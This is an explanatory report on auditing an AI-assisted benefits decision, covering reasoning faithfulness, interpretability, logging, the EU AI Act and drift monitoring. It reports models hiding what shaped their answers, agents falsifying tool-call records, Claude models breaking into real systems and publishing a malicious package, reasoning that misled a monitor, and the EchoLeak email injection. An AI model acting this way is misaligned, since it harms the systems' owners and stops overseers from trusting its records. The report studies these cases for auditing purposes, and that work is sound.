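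All 15 models were less likely to record that they had tailored an answer to the user's views when the clue to those views came from a tool than when it came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material than when a summary stated them. The models ranged from 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, and the pattern held for the largest. Telling the models to name their sources and explain how each had shaped the answer didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between user and tool in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed only because the models more often tailored answers to clues in the user's message without recording it.

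Gema and colleagues also tested whether another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, could detect the tailoring. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when given both the answer and the reasoning. The reasoning added at most 0.02 to the score when the clue was in the user's message, and nothing detectable when the clue came from a tool. The questions were matters of opinion, so the rates may not carry over to benefit claims. Still, nearly all of the benefits model's information about a claim comes from files and searches. If an employer's hostile remark in the file influenced the model's decision, the written reasoning might well omit it.

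Unfaithful reasoning can also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. An auditor could test the benefits model for this by asking whether the claimant left voluntarily and, separately, whether the claimant was forced to leave. If the model answered "yes" to both, that would show at least one justification was unreliable.

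### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A model can easily follow hints like these without mentioning them, because it only has to copy an answer. In 2025 Emmons and colleagues tested Gemini models with hints that took some calculation to decode. The models rarely followed those hints, and when they did, their reasoning showed the calculation. This supports the view that written reasoning is more informative when a model can't do the task without it.

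In 2026 Dhoot repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5. A simple hint gave the answer outright. A complex hint might state that, with A = 0, B = 1 and so on, the answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4. With X = 23 and D = 3, the remainder is 2, which means option C. With simple hints, the models silently chose the hinted option 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they did without a hint. With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points. The increase may have been smaller partly because models couldn't decode the complex hints or didn't try to, which would not show that their reasoning was faithful.

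What counts as complex depends on the model. Dhoot found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could multiply numbers of several digits without writing anything down, while most of the other models couldn't. Even when models could decode a hint silently, they usually wrote out the steps. They concealed the hint in at most 30% of the cases where they followed it, whatever the combination of model and task. Dhoot warns that this openness could disappear if developers trained models against the systems that monitor their reasoning.

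In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests judging a model's written reasoning by whether it contains enough information for developers to monitor the model, even if it leaves some things out. METR compares the reasoning to a scratchpad that the model uses to remember and plan. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) is more sceptical and argues that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

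These positions concern different uses, so they conflict less than they seem to. A model that plans a long and difficult task probably has to write down much of the plan, and a monitor can read it. Recommending refusal because a form contains the word "resigned" takes far less computation, and the model's answer may be fixed before it writes any reasons. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep producing reasoning long after their answer is fixed. For routine decisions, what the written reasoning contains is therefore more useful than what it omits. An auditor has good reason to investigate if the reasoning treats the claimant's postcode as a sign of fraud, but learns very little if it never mentions the postcode.

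### Tracing the computation

Circuit tracing tries to explain an answer without relying on the model's own words. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic set out the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Train a substitute for part of the model. The original's artificial neurons each respond to many unrelated things. The substitute has millions of units, called features, but only a few are active at a time, and many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as a city or a rhyme. (These are internal features, unlike the input features that Shapley values score.)
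2. Run one prompt and record which features become active. Add a correction for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. The result is a network of arrows from the prompt to the output.
4. Remove the weak arrows, then have people label the remaining features and group similar ones.
5. Suppress or strengthen some of the features in the original model, and check that its output changes as the diagram predicts.

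In the best-known example, the model had to add 36 and 59. The diagram showed two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, while the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That explanation is correct arithmetic, but it isn't a faithful account of how the model got the answer. A plausible reason is that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to do addition by predicting the right answer.

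An auditor would like to run the same test on the refused claim, but the method rarely gives such a clear picture. The researchers got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the diagram covered a fraction of the computation. A person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, and a benefit claim with its guidance passages runs to thousands. The original method also didn't explain the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence each new one. The diagram could therefore show that the word "resigned" mattered, but not why the model focused on it.

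Anthropic extended the method to attention later in 2025 and released software for tracing models with downloadable weights. Outside researchers can use it on those models, but not on commercial models whose weights are secret. The method still faces a basic objection, which is that a feature can help to reproduce a model's internal activity without being a real part of the computation (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). Step 5 is meant to guard against this, but only for the features that someone tests.

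### Models built to be interpretable

If explanations of opaque models are this unreliable, an organisation could choose a model that people can understand directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An explanation that matched the original model in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which.

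Rudin's best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The whole model is a short list of rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. Anyone can check the list for mistakes or argue that a rule is unfair. Rudin accepts that such models can take more expertise and computation to build. Her evidence on accuracy comes mostly from tables of meaningful features, such as age and income, rather than free text.

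That is a problem for the benefits office, because people describe in their own words why they left a job. The office could still use a language model only to extract facts, such as whether the claimant resigned and whether they were caring for a relative, and let published rules determine the recommendation. The model might misread the form, but a caseworker could check each extracted fact against what the claimant wrote.

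Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, tried to make the language model itself interpretable. They used software to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts. They then trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to pass its internal results through a layer of these concepts just before it chooses its words. The score of each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and from unnamed parts. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the output changes.

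The concept layer seems to reduce performance only modestly, and it accounts for 4% of the parameters. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison mixes the effect of interpretability with the effect of less training. In a more informative experiment, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance by a small, roughly constant amount, and the models' interpretability scores improved as they grew.

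The company that built the model produced these results and also defined the measures of interpretability. In this design, the sum shows exactly how the concepts led to a word, but the concepts themselves come from a large neural network that people can't read directly. Steerling-8B might therefore show that a "voluntary resignation" concept produced the word "refuse", but not why that concept was active for someone who had resigned to care for a relative.

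Madsen and colleagues also say that the model can trace an output to training data by retrieving text with similar concepts, but this similarity doesn't show that the text caused the output. Input scores, written reasoning and circuit tracing don't identify the responsible training data at all. A circuit might include a feature for resignation, but finding the documents that created the feature would require training data attribution.

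### What the AI Act requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. The system must be listed in Annex III, and systems for critical infrastructure are excluded. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't apply where EU law already provides it elsewhere, and EU or national law can restrict it.

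The duty to explain would probably cover a refused benefit claim, and it would fall on the office, not on its supplier. The office could describe the system's role without any of the technical methods, mainly by knowing its own procedure. The model read the form and some guidance and recommended refusal, and a caseworker saw the recommendation and agreed.

The main elements of the decision are harder to explain. The model's one-line reason is clear, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so the office shouldn't pass it on unchecked. A page of Shapley values might be accurate by its own definition and still mean nothing to the claimant. Circuit tracing is far too slow and incomplete, and it requires the model's weights, which the office doesn't have. A readable set of rules would work best, if the office used one, because the rule that applied would be the explanation.

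With its existing system, the office could give the rule and the facts that the caseworker relied on, and support any statement about the model with reruns. It might be able to tell the claimant that the March model recommended refusal when the form gave resignation as the reason for leaving, but payment when that answer alone was changed to redundancy. This statement is specific, and someone else can check it as long as the March model still exists. It wouldn't show which training documents led the model to treat a resignation as voluntary when the person had left to care for a relative, but Article 86 doesn't mention training data.

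## What can logs reconstruct, and what do they leave out?

The benefits office can test what would have changed the March recommendation only if the log contains the claim form, the instructions and the guidance passages exactly as the model received them.

### The record for one refused claim

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, using tools such as a web browser or a database. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need after an agent causes harm. It recommends recording the inputs and outputs of every part of the system, not just the model. If software shortens a long claim form before sending it to the model, for example, a copy of the original form won't show that the model never received the last page.

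A full record of the refused claim might look like this:

| Field | What to record | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the software sent the claim, when the model answered and when the caseworker decided | Which rules applied that day, and how long did the caseworker have? |
| Input | The claim exactly as the model received it | Did the model receive the claimant's reason for resigning? |
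| Model version | An exact identifier for the weights, plus the settings | Which model would an auditor have to run again? |
| Instructions | The full text, including any stored memory | Had someone told the system to be strict about resignations? |
| Retrieved passages | Their text, order and document versions | Which rules did the model receive, and was the carers' exemption among them? |
| Tool calls | Each request to another system, with the result or error | Did the system look up the claimant's employment record, and did that work? |
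| Output | The recommendation, the one-line reason and any longer reasoning | What did the model produce before anyone edited it? |
| Reviewer | Who decided, and what the screen showed them | Could the caseworker see what the claimant had written? |
| Action taken | The decision, the letter and any later reversal | What does the office have to undo? |

Errors are easy to leave out of a log, but they can explain why an agent behaved as it did. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that sometimes gives generic advice because a limit on requests stops it from looking up the customer's orders. Without a record of the failed look-up, the advice looks like poor judgement.

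The entries also need a shared case number, so an auditor can follow one claim from beginning to end. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for a chain of entries that runs from the source data through the decision to its effects, with a minimum set of fields at each stage.

### Three levels of reconstruction

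An auditor can establish what happened from the record alone. It might show that the model received three passages at 10:42 and recommended refusal, and that the caseworker agreed four minutes later. This doesn't require the model, so the auditor can do it even if the supplier has gone out of business.

To rerun the decision, according to Ezell and colleagues, investigators also need the same model version and software environment, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. If the rerun gives a different answer, investigators have to work out whether the record is incomplete or the difference is due to chance.

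To find what would have changed the decision, an investigator has to rerun it many times, altering one detail each time, as in the tests that remove or rewrite guidance passages. This is harder with an agent, because an altered run may make a tool call that the original run didn't, and the log will have no result for it. The investigator then has to supply a plausible result, so the rerun is partly a simulation.

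### Identical requests, different answers

Even a rerun with nothing changed can produce a different output. If the software always takes the most probable token, the same input should give the same output, as it did in Khan and Bhuyan's citation tests, but on a shared commercial server it often doesn't.

In 2025 researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and got 80 different outputs. These figures come from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a summary by Morph, a company that sells code-editing models.

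The differences come from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because the computer rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101, because it rounds 100.8 up.

Variation in a model's results comes more from the load on the server than from the unpredictable order in which a graphics chip finishes simultaneous calculations, according to researchers quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) in *11th September 2025*. To save time, a server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software groups its additions. A claimant's result can therefore depend slightly on how many other people's requests arrived at the same moment. The order in which calculations finish is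 the usual explanation, but the researchers argue that a model's calculations rarely depend on it.

These rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two possible tokens are almost equally probable. But once two runs produce different tokens, each later token is predicted from different text, and the two outputs can become very different.

The researchers rewrote the arithmetic routines so that the order of additions no longer depends on batch size. All 1,000 outputs then matched. According to Morph, the change requires about 34% more computing.

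These routines would help with the benefits claim only if the supplier was already using them in March. If it adopted them in May, the reruns would agree with one another but might not match the March server's answer. Without the routines, the auditor could run the claim 200 times and count the refusals. The experiment counted different texts, not different conclusions, so a one-word recommendation may well be more stable than its figures suggest. But if the model recommended refusal in only 110 of the 200 runs, the original recommendation could almost as easily have gone the other way, and the claimant would surely want to know that.

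### Who writes the record

An agent can write its own account of its work, such as "I checked the employment register and found a resignation." The software that carries out the agent's tool calls can record the same events without relying on the model. If the agent says it checked the register but the software's log has no record of it, the auditor should trust the log.

That holds only if the agent can't interfere with the recording. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified records of some tool calls. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out that agents had also edited logs afterwards.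 Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, and the transcripts didn't give times for individual actions. An office that uses agents should therefore keep the log on a system the agents can't write to.

People can also alter logs. A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. For each new record $r_i$, the software calculates

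$$h_i = H(r_i \,\Vert\, h_{i-1}),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $\Vert$ means joining two texts together, and $h_{i-1}$ is the fingerprint of the record before. If someone rewrites the March record in April, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the log. Correcting that fingerprint would break the next link, and so on to the end of the chain. A person with full control of the log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the office should send the latest one to an outside body each day. A recalculated chain wouldn't match the outside copy.

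The chain protects a record only from the moment the software writes it. If the software logged the wrong guidance passage on 10 March, the chain preserves the mistake. If it never logged a tool call, the chain shows no gap. The auditor can catch some omissions by comparing the log with an independent source, for instance by checking that every refusal letter has a matching entry.

### How Anthropic investigated its own models

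In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment, leaving the connection open. Anthropic had transcripts of the models' actions and written reasoning and could still run the models, so it could attempt all three levels of reconstruction.

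Nobody noticed the incidents in these transcripts for months. Anthropic's first account of them, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes a review that began on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. The search missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

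The transcripts answered most questions about what the models did. In the most worrying run, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet around its 30th action. By about the 70th, it had decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. It published the package after about 1,400 actions, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic still had to correct some details. It had written that another model got into several neighbouring systems, but that model had tried several and got into only one.

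It was harder to establish why the models did these things. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased, and that the company shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. One reason was a test in which researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

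Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. In one test, researchers added signs that the internet was real just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload. In 88% of replays, up from about 11%, the model then wrote that the target might be real. But it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its planned route.

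Another replay showed that a single transcript can mislead. In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that an internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The replays were approximate because they started partway through a run and, in the longer ones, another Claude model made up the tool results.

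The models' beliefs remained a matter of judgement. Tools that examine a model's internal activity gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and they couldn't find a single cause in its training. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action doesn't prove a model is misaligned, and that closer investigation has mostly turned up benign explanations. Closer investigation made the models look worse, however, in Anthropic's case.

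The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors, which checks transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, but about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left the messages, tool calls and results. An auditor at the benefits office might do well to read the software's record before the model's written reasoning.

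### When the model has been retired

If the supplier has deleted the March model, the auditor can rerun the claim only on a later version, which may behave differently. When Anthropic replayed the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in only about 23% of replays, while the newer Claude Opus 5 held back every time. An investigator who had only the newer model might have dismissed the original behaviour as a fluke.

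A supplier can retire a model without deleting it. METR reports that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted a model after the Hugging Face incident and restricted researchers' access to it. According to the news site The Decoder, METR argues that independent investigators should be able to run every model involved in an incident and interview the developer's staff. The benefits office could similarly ask for a contract that requires the supplier to keep each version until the appeal period ends and to let an auditor run it.

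### Storage, privacy and retention

Storage is a minor obstacle. If the full record of a claim takes up 50 kilobytes, 100,000 claims a year would take up 5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Keeping old versions of the model takes more space. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving a version every month would take just under 200 gigabytes a year.

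Privacy is a bigger problem, because the details that explain a decision are often the sensitive ones. The claim form describes a relative's illness, and without that description nobody can tell whether the carers' exemption applied. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let a malicious email with hidden commands extract private data. The public notices left out the sensitive details, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed to recognise the commands as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting the logs in incident reports and keeping complete ones for investigators who ask.

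The office may also have to delete personal data eventually, which would break a hash chain that contained it. To avoid this, it can store the personal details separately and put only their hash in the chain, with a random number mixed in so that nobody can work out the details by guessing. The rest of the chain can still be checked after the details are deleted.

A log is useful only if it lasts until someone complains. Ezell and colleagues (2025) report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. Under a 30-day limit, the supplier would have deleted its copy of the March claim by 9 April, a month before the auditor opened the file. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that developers can extend if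 an incident needs further investigation, and longer storage from the start for riskier uses.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, the logs must help to identify situations in which the system could present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also help the provider to monitor the system once it is on the market, and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to monitor its operation. The listed purposes don't include explaining a single decision to the person affected, although logs kept for the other purposes may help with that.

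The Act specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. They include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. *Record-Keeping*, a set of draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP, wrongly presents similar fields as the minimum for every high-risk system. The appliedAI Institute points out that, outside remote biometric identification, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

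Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Each party is responsible only for the logs under its control, so if the log exists only on the supplier's servers, the benefits office may have nothing to keep. Its contract should therefore entitle it to a copy.

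Six months can be too short a time to keep a log. The office could delete the March record in September, before a claimant who was slow to find a lawyer had challenged the refusal. Anthropic found its January incident in August, when a log kept for only six months would already have been deleted. None of the three articles expressly requires anyone to keep old versions of a model or its source documents, or to make a log tamper-evident.

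*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together. Many failures arise from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercises. An ordinary log would show that the caseworker clicked "accept" on 10 March, but not whether they had opened the claim form. The argument is untested because the logging rules don't yet apply.

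These duties may not apply to many agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent that makes purchases or writes software could therefore take thousands of actions that Article 12 doesn't require anyone to log.

Technical standards could supply the missing detail, but they are late. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. A separate European standard, prEN 18229-1, was only at the stage where national bodies comment. In September, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a catalogue entry from early 2026, gives June 2027 as the publication date for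 the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. That would leave suppliers less than six months before the logging rules apply to systems like the benefits office's.

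## How can a system be monitored when its data or model keeps changing?

A good log can show what happened to one claim in March, but the benefits office also needs to know whether its system is getting worse. The claims, rules, guidance and model all change from month to month, so an error rate measured before the launch may be a poor estimate of the current one.

### Two kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs to a system or in how those inputs relate to correct answers. Input drift is a change in the mix of inputs. If a local factory closes, for example, a claims office receives more claims from people who were made redundant. The correct answer to each claim stays the same, so the model may still work well.

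Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the relation between inputs and correct answers. Suppose that from 1 April, a new law lets people claim benefits if they resigned to retrain. The same form from someone who did so should lead to a refusal in March but a payment in April.

Concept drift can be impossible to see in the inputs. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, added artificial drift to a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions and tested warning signs that don't require knowing which transactions were fraudulent. They always detected input drift, whether or not concept drift came with it, but they missed concept drift on its own. Better statistics wouldn't have helped, because an unchanged model given the same inputs produces the same outputs, with the same refusal rate and confidence.

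Tools that estimate accuracy from a model's own confidence can miss errors caused by a change in the law. If a model is 90% confident in each of 1,000 recommendations, and its confidence has been reliable so far, about 900 of them should be right. After the law changes, the model is just as confident as before, so the estimate stays at about 900 however many recommendations are now wrong.

### Measuring input drift

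Lenders often measure input drift with the population stability index, or PSI. They sort cases into bins and compare each bin's current share $P_j$ with its earlier share $q_j$. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the formula as

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (P_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}.$$

The benefits office could apply it to people's reasons for leaving their jobs:

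| Reason for leaving | Earlier share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| End of contract | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Resignation | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | **0.063** |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The office would therefore get no alarm, although the share of resignations has risen by half. If the model is wrong on 21% of resignations and 1% of other claims, its overall error rate has risen from 5% to 7%. If the law had changed while the mix of claims stayed the same, the PSI would have been zero.

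The rule of thumb also doesn't account for the number of cases. With ten bins and only 100 claims in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18. With 10,000 claims in each period, it produces about 0.002. The rule can also miss a real shift. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a shift with an average PSI above 0.25, but 27.5% of the simulated datasets still fell below that level. The PSI is an easy way to notice that the claims have changed, but it doesn't measure whether the decisions are right.

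### A detector that adds up errors

To find out whether decisions are right, someone has to check a sample of them. If the office tested each week whether the error rate had risen above 5%, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%. Sequential detectors avoid this by controlling the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

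One of the oldest is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which dates from 1954. To detect a rise from 5% to 7%, the office could use a simple version of it:

1. Choose a reference value between the two rates, here 6%, and start a running total at zero.
2. For each claim that someone checks, add 0.94 if the decision was wrong and subtract 0.06 if it was right.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
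4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a chosen limit.

The total after claim $t$ is $C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + e_t - 0.06)$, where $e_t$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. At an error rate of 5%, each claim lowers the total by 0.01 on average, so it keeps returning to zero. At 7%, each claim raises it by 0.01 on average. The reset to zero stops a long run of good decisions from masking a recent decline. A lower limit gives faster alarms but more false ones, so the office would set the limit by simulation.

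Checking claims is expensive, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the error rate with few human checks. A second model judges a large number of cases, and a small set checked by people is used to correct its estimate. Suppose the second model judges 10,000 decisions and finds 4% wrong. On a separate 200 that people also checked, it finds 4% wrong but the people find 7%. The corrected estimate is $4\% + (7\% - 4\%) = 7\%$. On average this estimate is right however bad the second model is, though a bad one makes it less precise.

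Zhang and colleagues' detector raises an alarm when the average error rate since launch is clearly above the original rate plus a chosen margin. In tests on images, language models and telecommunications, they found that it was more accurate and faster than methods that used only checked cases or only unchecked ones. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends this kind of test to models that adapt themselves while in use. But an average since launch responds slowly to a later rise in errors. After a year at a 5% error rate and three months at 9%, the average would be only 5.8%.

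### Waiting for outcomes

Even a good detector needs enough cases. Suppose the office wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 5% to 7%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm from a single test. The standard formula for the number of claims it must check is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} + 0.842\sqrt{0.07 \times 0.93}}{0.07 - 0.05}\right)^2 \approx 820.$$

At 100 claims a week, collecting 820 takes about 58 days. If the office learns only after 60 days whether a decision was right, for instance through appeals, the last outcomes arrive about 118 days after the error rate rose. By then, a supplier that updates the model every month will have replaced it three times.

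The 820 claims also come from two versions of the model, so the result may not apply to either. A single version handles only about 430 of these claims in its month of use, which is enough to detect a rise to about 8% but not to 7%.

Solozobov calls the wait for outcomes a "blind period". It lasts days or weeks in card fraud, until customers report charges they didn't make, and can last years in medicine. Regulated companies may then need months more to test and release a fix.

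The benefits office could shorten the wait by having experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of claims again within days, without seeing the model's recommendation. This is possible because the correct answer to a claim depends mostly on law and evidence. If they reviewed 400 claims a week, the office would have its 820 in about two weeks. The reviewers would also make mistakes, and they would miss anything the claimant left off the form. A bank can't do this for loans, because no expert can look up today whether a borrower will default next year.

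### Outcomes that never arrive

Some outcomes never become known. A bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. The benefits office records a refusal as correct if nobody appeals it.

Suppose the office refuses 200 claims, 40 of them wrongly, and ten of those 40 claimants appeal and win. The recorded error rate among refusals is then 5%, but the true rate is 20%. If the office rewrites its refusal letter and fewer people appeal, the recorded rate falls further even though the decisions are no better. Medical researchers have called a version of this problem verification bias since at least the 1980s. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy after a positive test, so they seldom discover the cases the test missed.

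The remedy is to review a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody has appealed. This takes staff time, but no statistical adjustment of the appeals can fully replace it, because people who appeal may differ from those who don't in ways the office never records.

### When acting on a warning makes it look wrong

Monitoring can also underestimate a model's accuracy when people act on its predictions. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will need to return within 30 days, and doctors arrange early follow-up appointments for those it flags. It flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would have returned without the appointments, which prevent half of those returns. Only 30 patients return, so the model appears to have been right about 30 patients instead of 60, and a manager might withdraw it for raising false alarms.

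This is an example of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data that people later judge it by. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) writes $D(\theta)$ for the data that arises once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss on that data:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(\theta, z)\big].$$

The parameters appear twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the cases it receives. A low error rate on last year's data therefore does not guarantee a low error rate once people respond to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of bank customers who rearrange their finances to suit a credit model. The bank can retrain the model, but the customers will adapt again. Similarly, claimants who learn that the word "resigned" leads to refusal might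 start to write "left by agreement".

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of monitoring a hospital model like this one. One is to give extra weight to the few high-risk patients who don't get a follow-up appointment, so that they also represent the many who do. A patient who had a one-in-four chance of going without an appointment counts four times. The hospital knows these chances exactly if it assigns appointments partly at random. Otherwise it has to estimate them from doctors' past choices, which works only if the records contain everything that influenced both those choices and the outcome. Weighting fails if doctors always follow the model, because then no high-risk patients go without an appointment.

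The researchers simulated a sudden decline in performance in twelve settings and measured how soon each method raised an alarm. A method that did not account for the effect of treatment was the fastest when the decline affected all patients, partly because the appointments had already made the model look worse, but it was among the slowest in some other settings. Among the methods that did account for treatment, the best overall tested whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients. It needs no weights, but its alarms are harder to interpret because the model may have been wrong about a small group from the start.

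Randomly assigning appointments sped up detection when the decline was among patients with an appointment, because more patients then had one, but slowed it when the decline was among patients without one.

### Trust, retraining and late alarms

A hospital could instead monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes the model hasn't altered. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, showed that this can work without weights, provided the detector compares patients with the same predicted risk. The method also requires either that doctors' choices depend only on recorded information, or that any bias in those choices stays constant over time.

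This approach works worst when doctors trust the model most. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the model became less accurate, mainly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than with less trusting doctors because hardly any of those patients remained in the monitoring data.

In simulations, continual retraining also delayed the median alarm by 80 patients after a large shift. After a small shift, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, often because retraining had already repaired the model. This is a good outcome if the repair is real. The researchers describe the alarm time as the result of a competition between monitoring and updating.

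The study also tested the method on records from 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicted nausea after surgery. With a fixed model, monitoring began in December 2019 and the alarm came in late 2020. The chart suggested that the change had begun in May, during the pandemic, so detection took several months even though the study treated outcomes as known at once. A version retrained after every ten patients raised no alarm. Its ability to rank patients by risk improved from 0.59 to 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so it was still mediocre. The absence of alarms meant only that its risk estimates had stayed about as reliable as they were at the start.

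The researchers retrained the model on 40% of the cases and kept the other 60% for monitoring, because the method requires separate data for each. The benefits office's supplier trains on every case in which a caseworker overruled the model. It would need to set some of those aside for monitoring, along with a random sample of cases in which the caseworker agreed.

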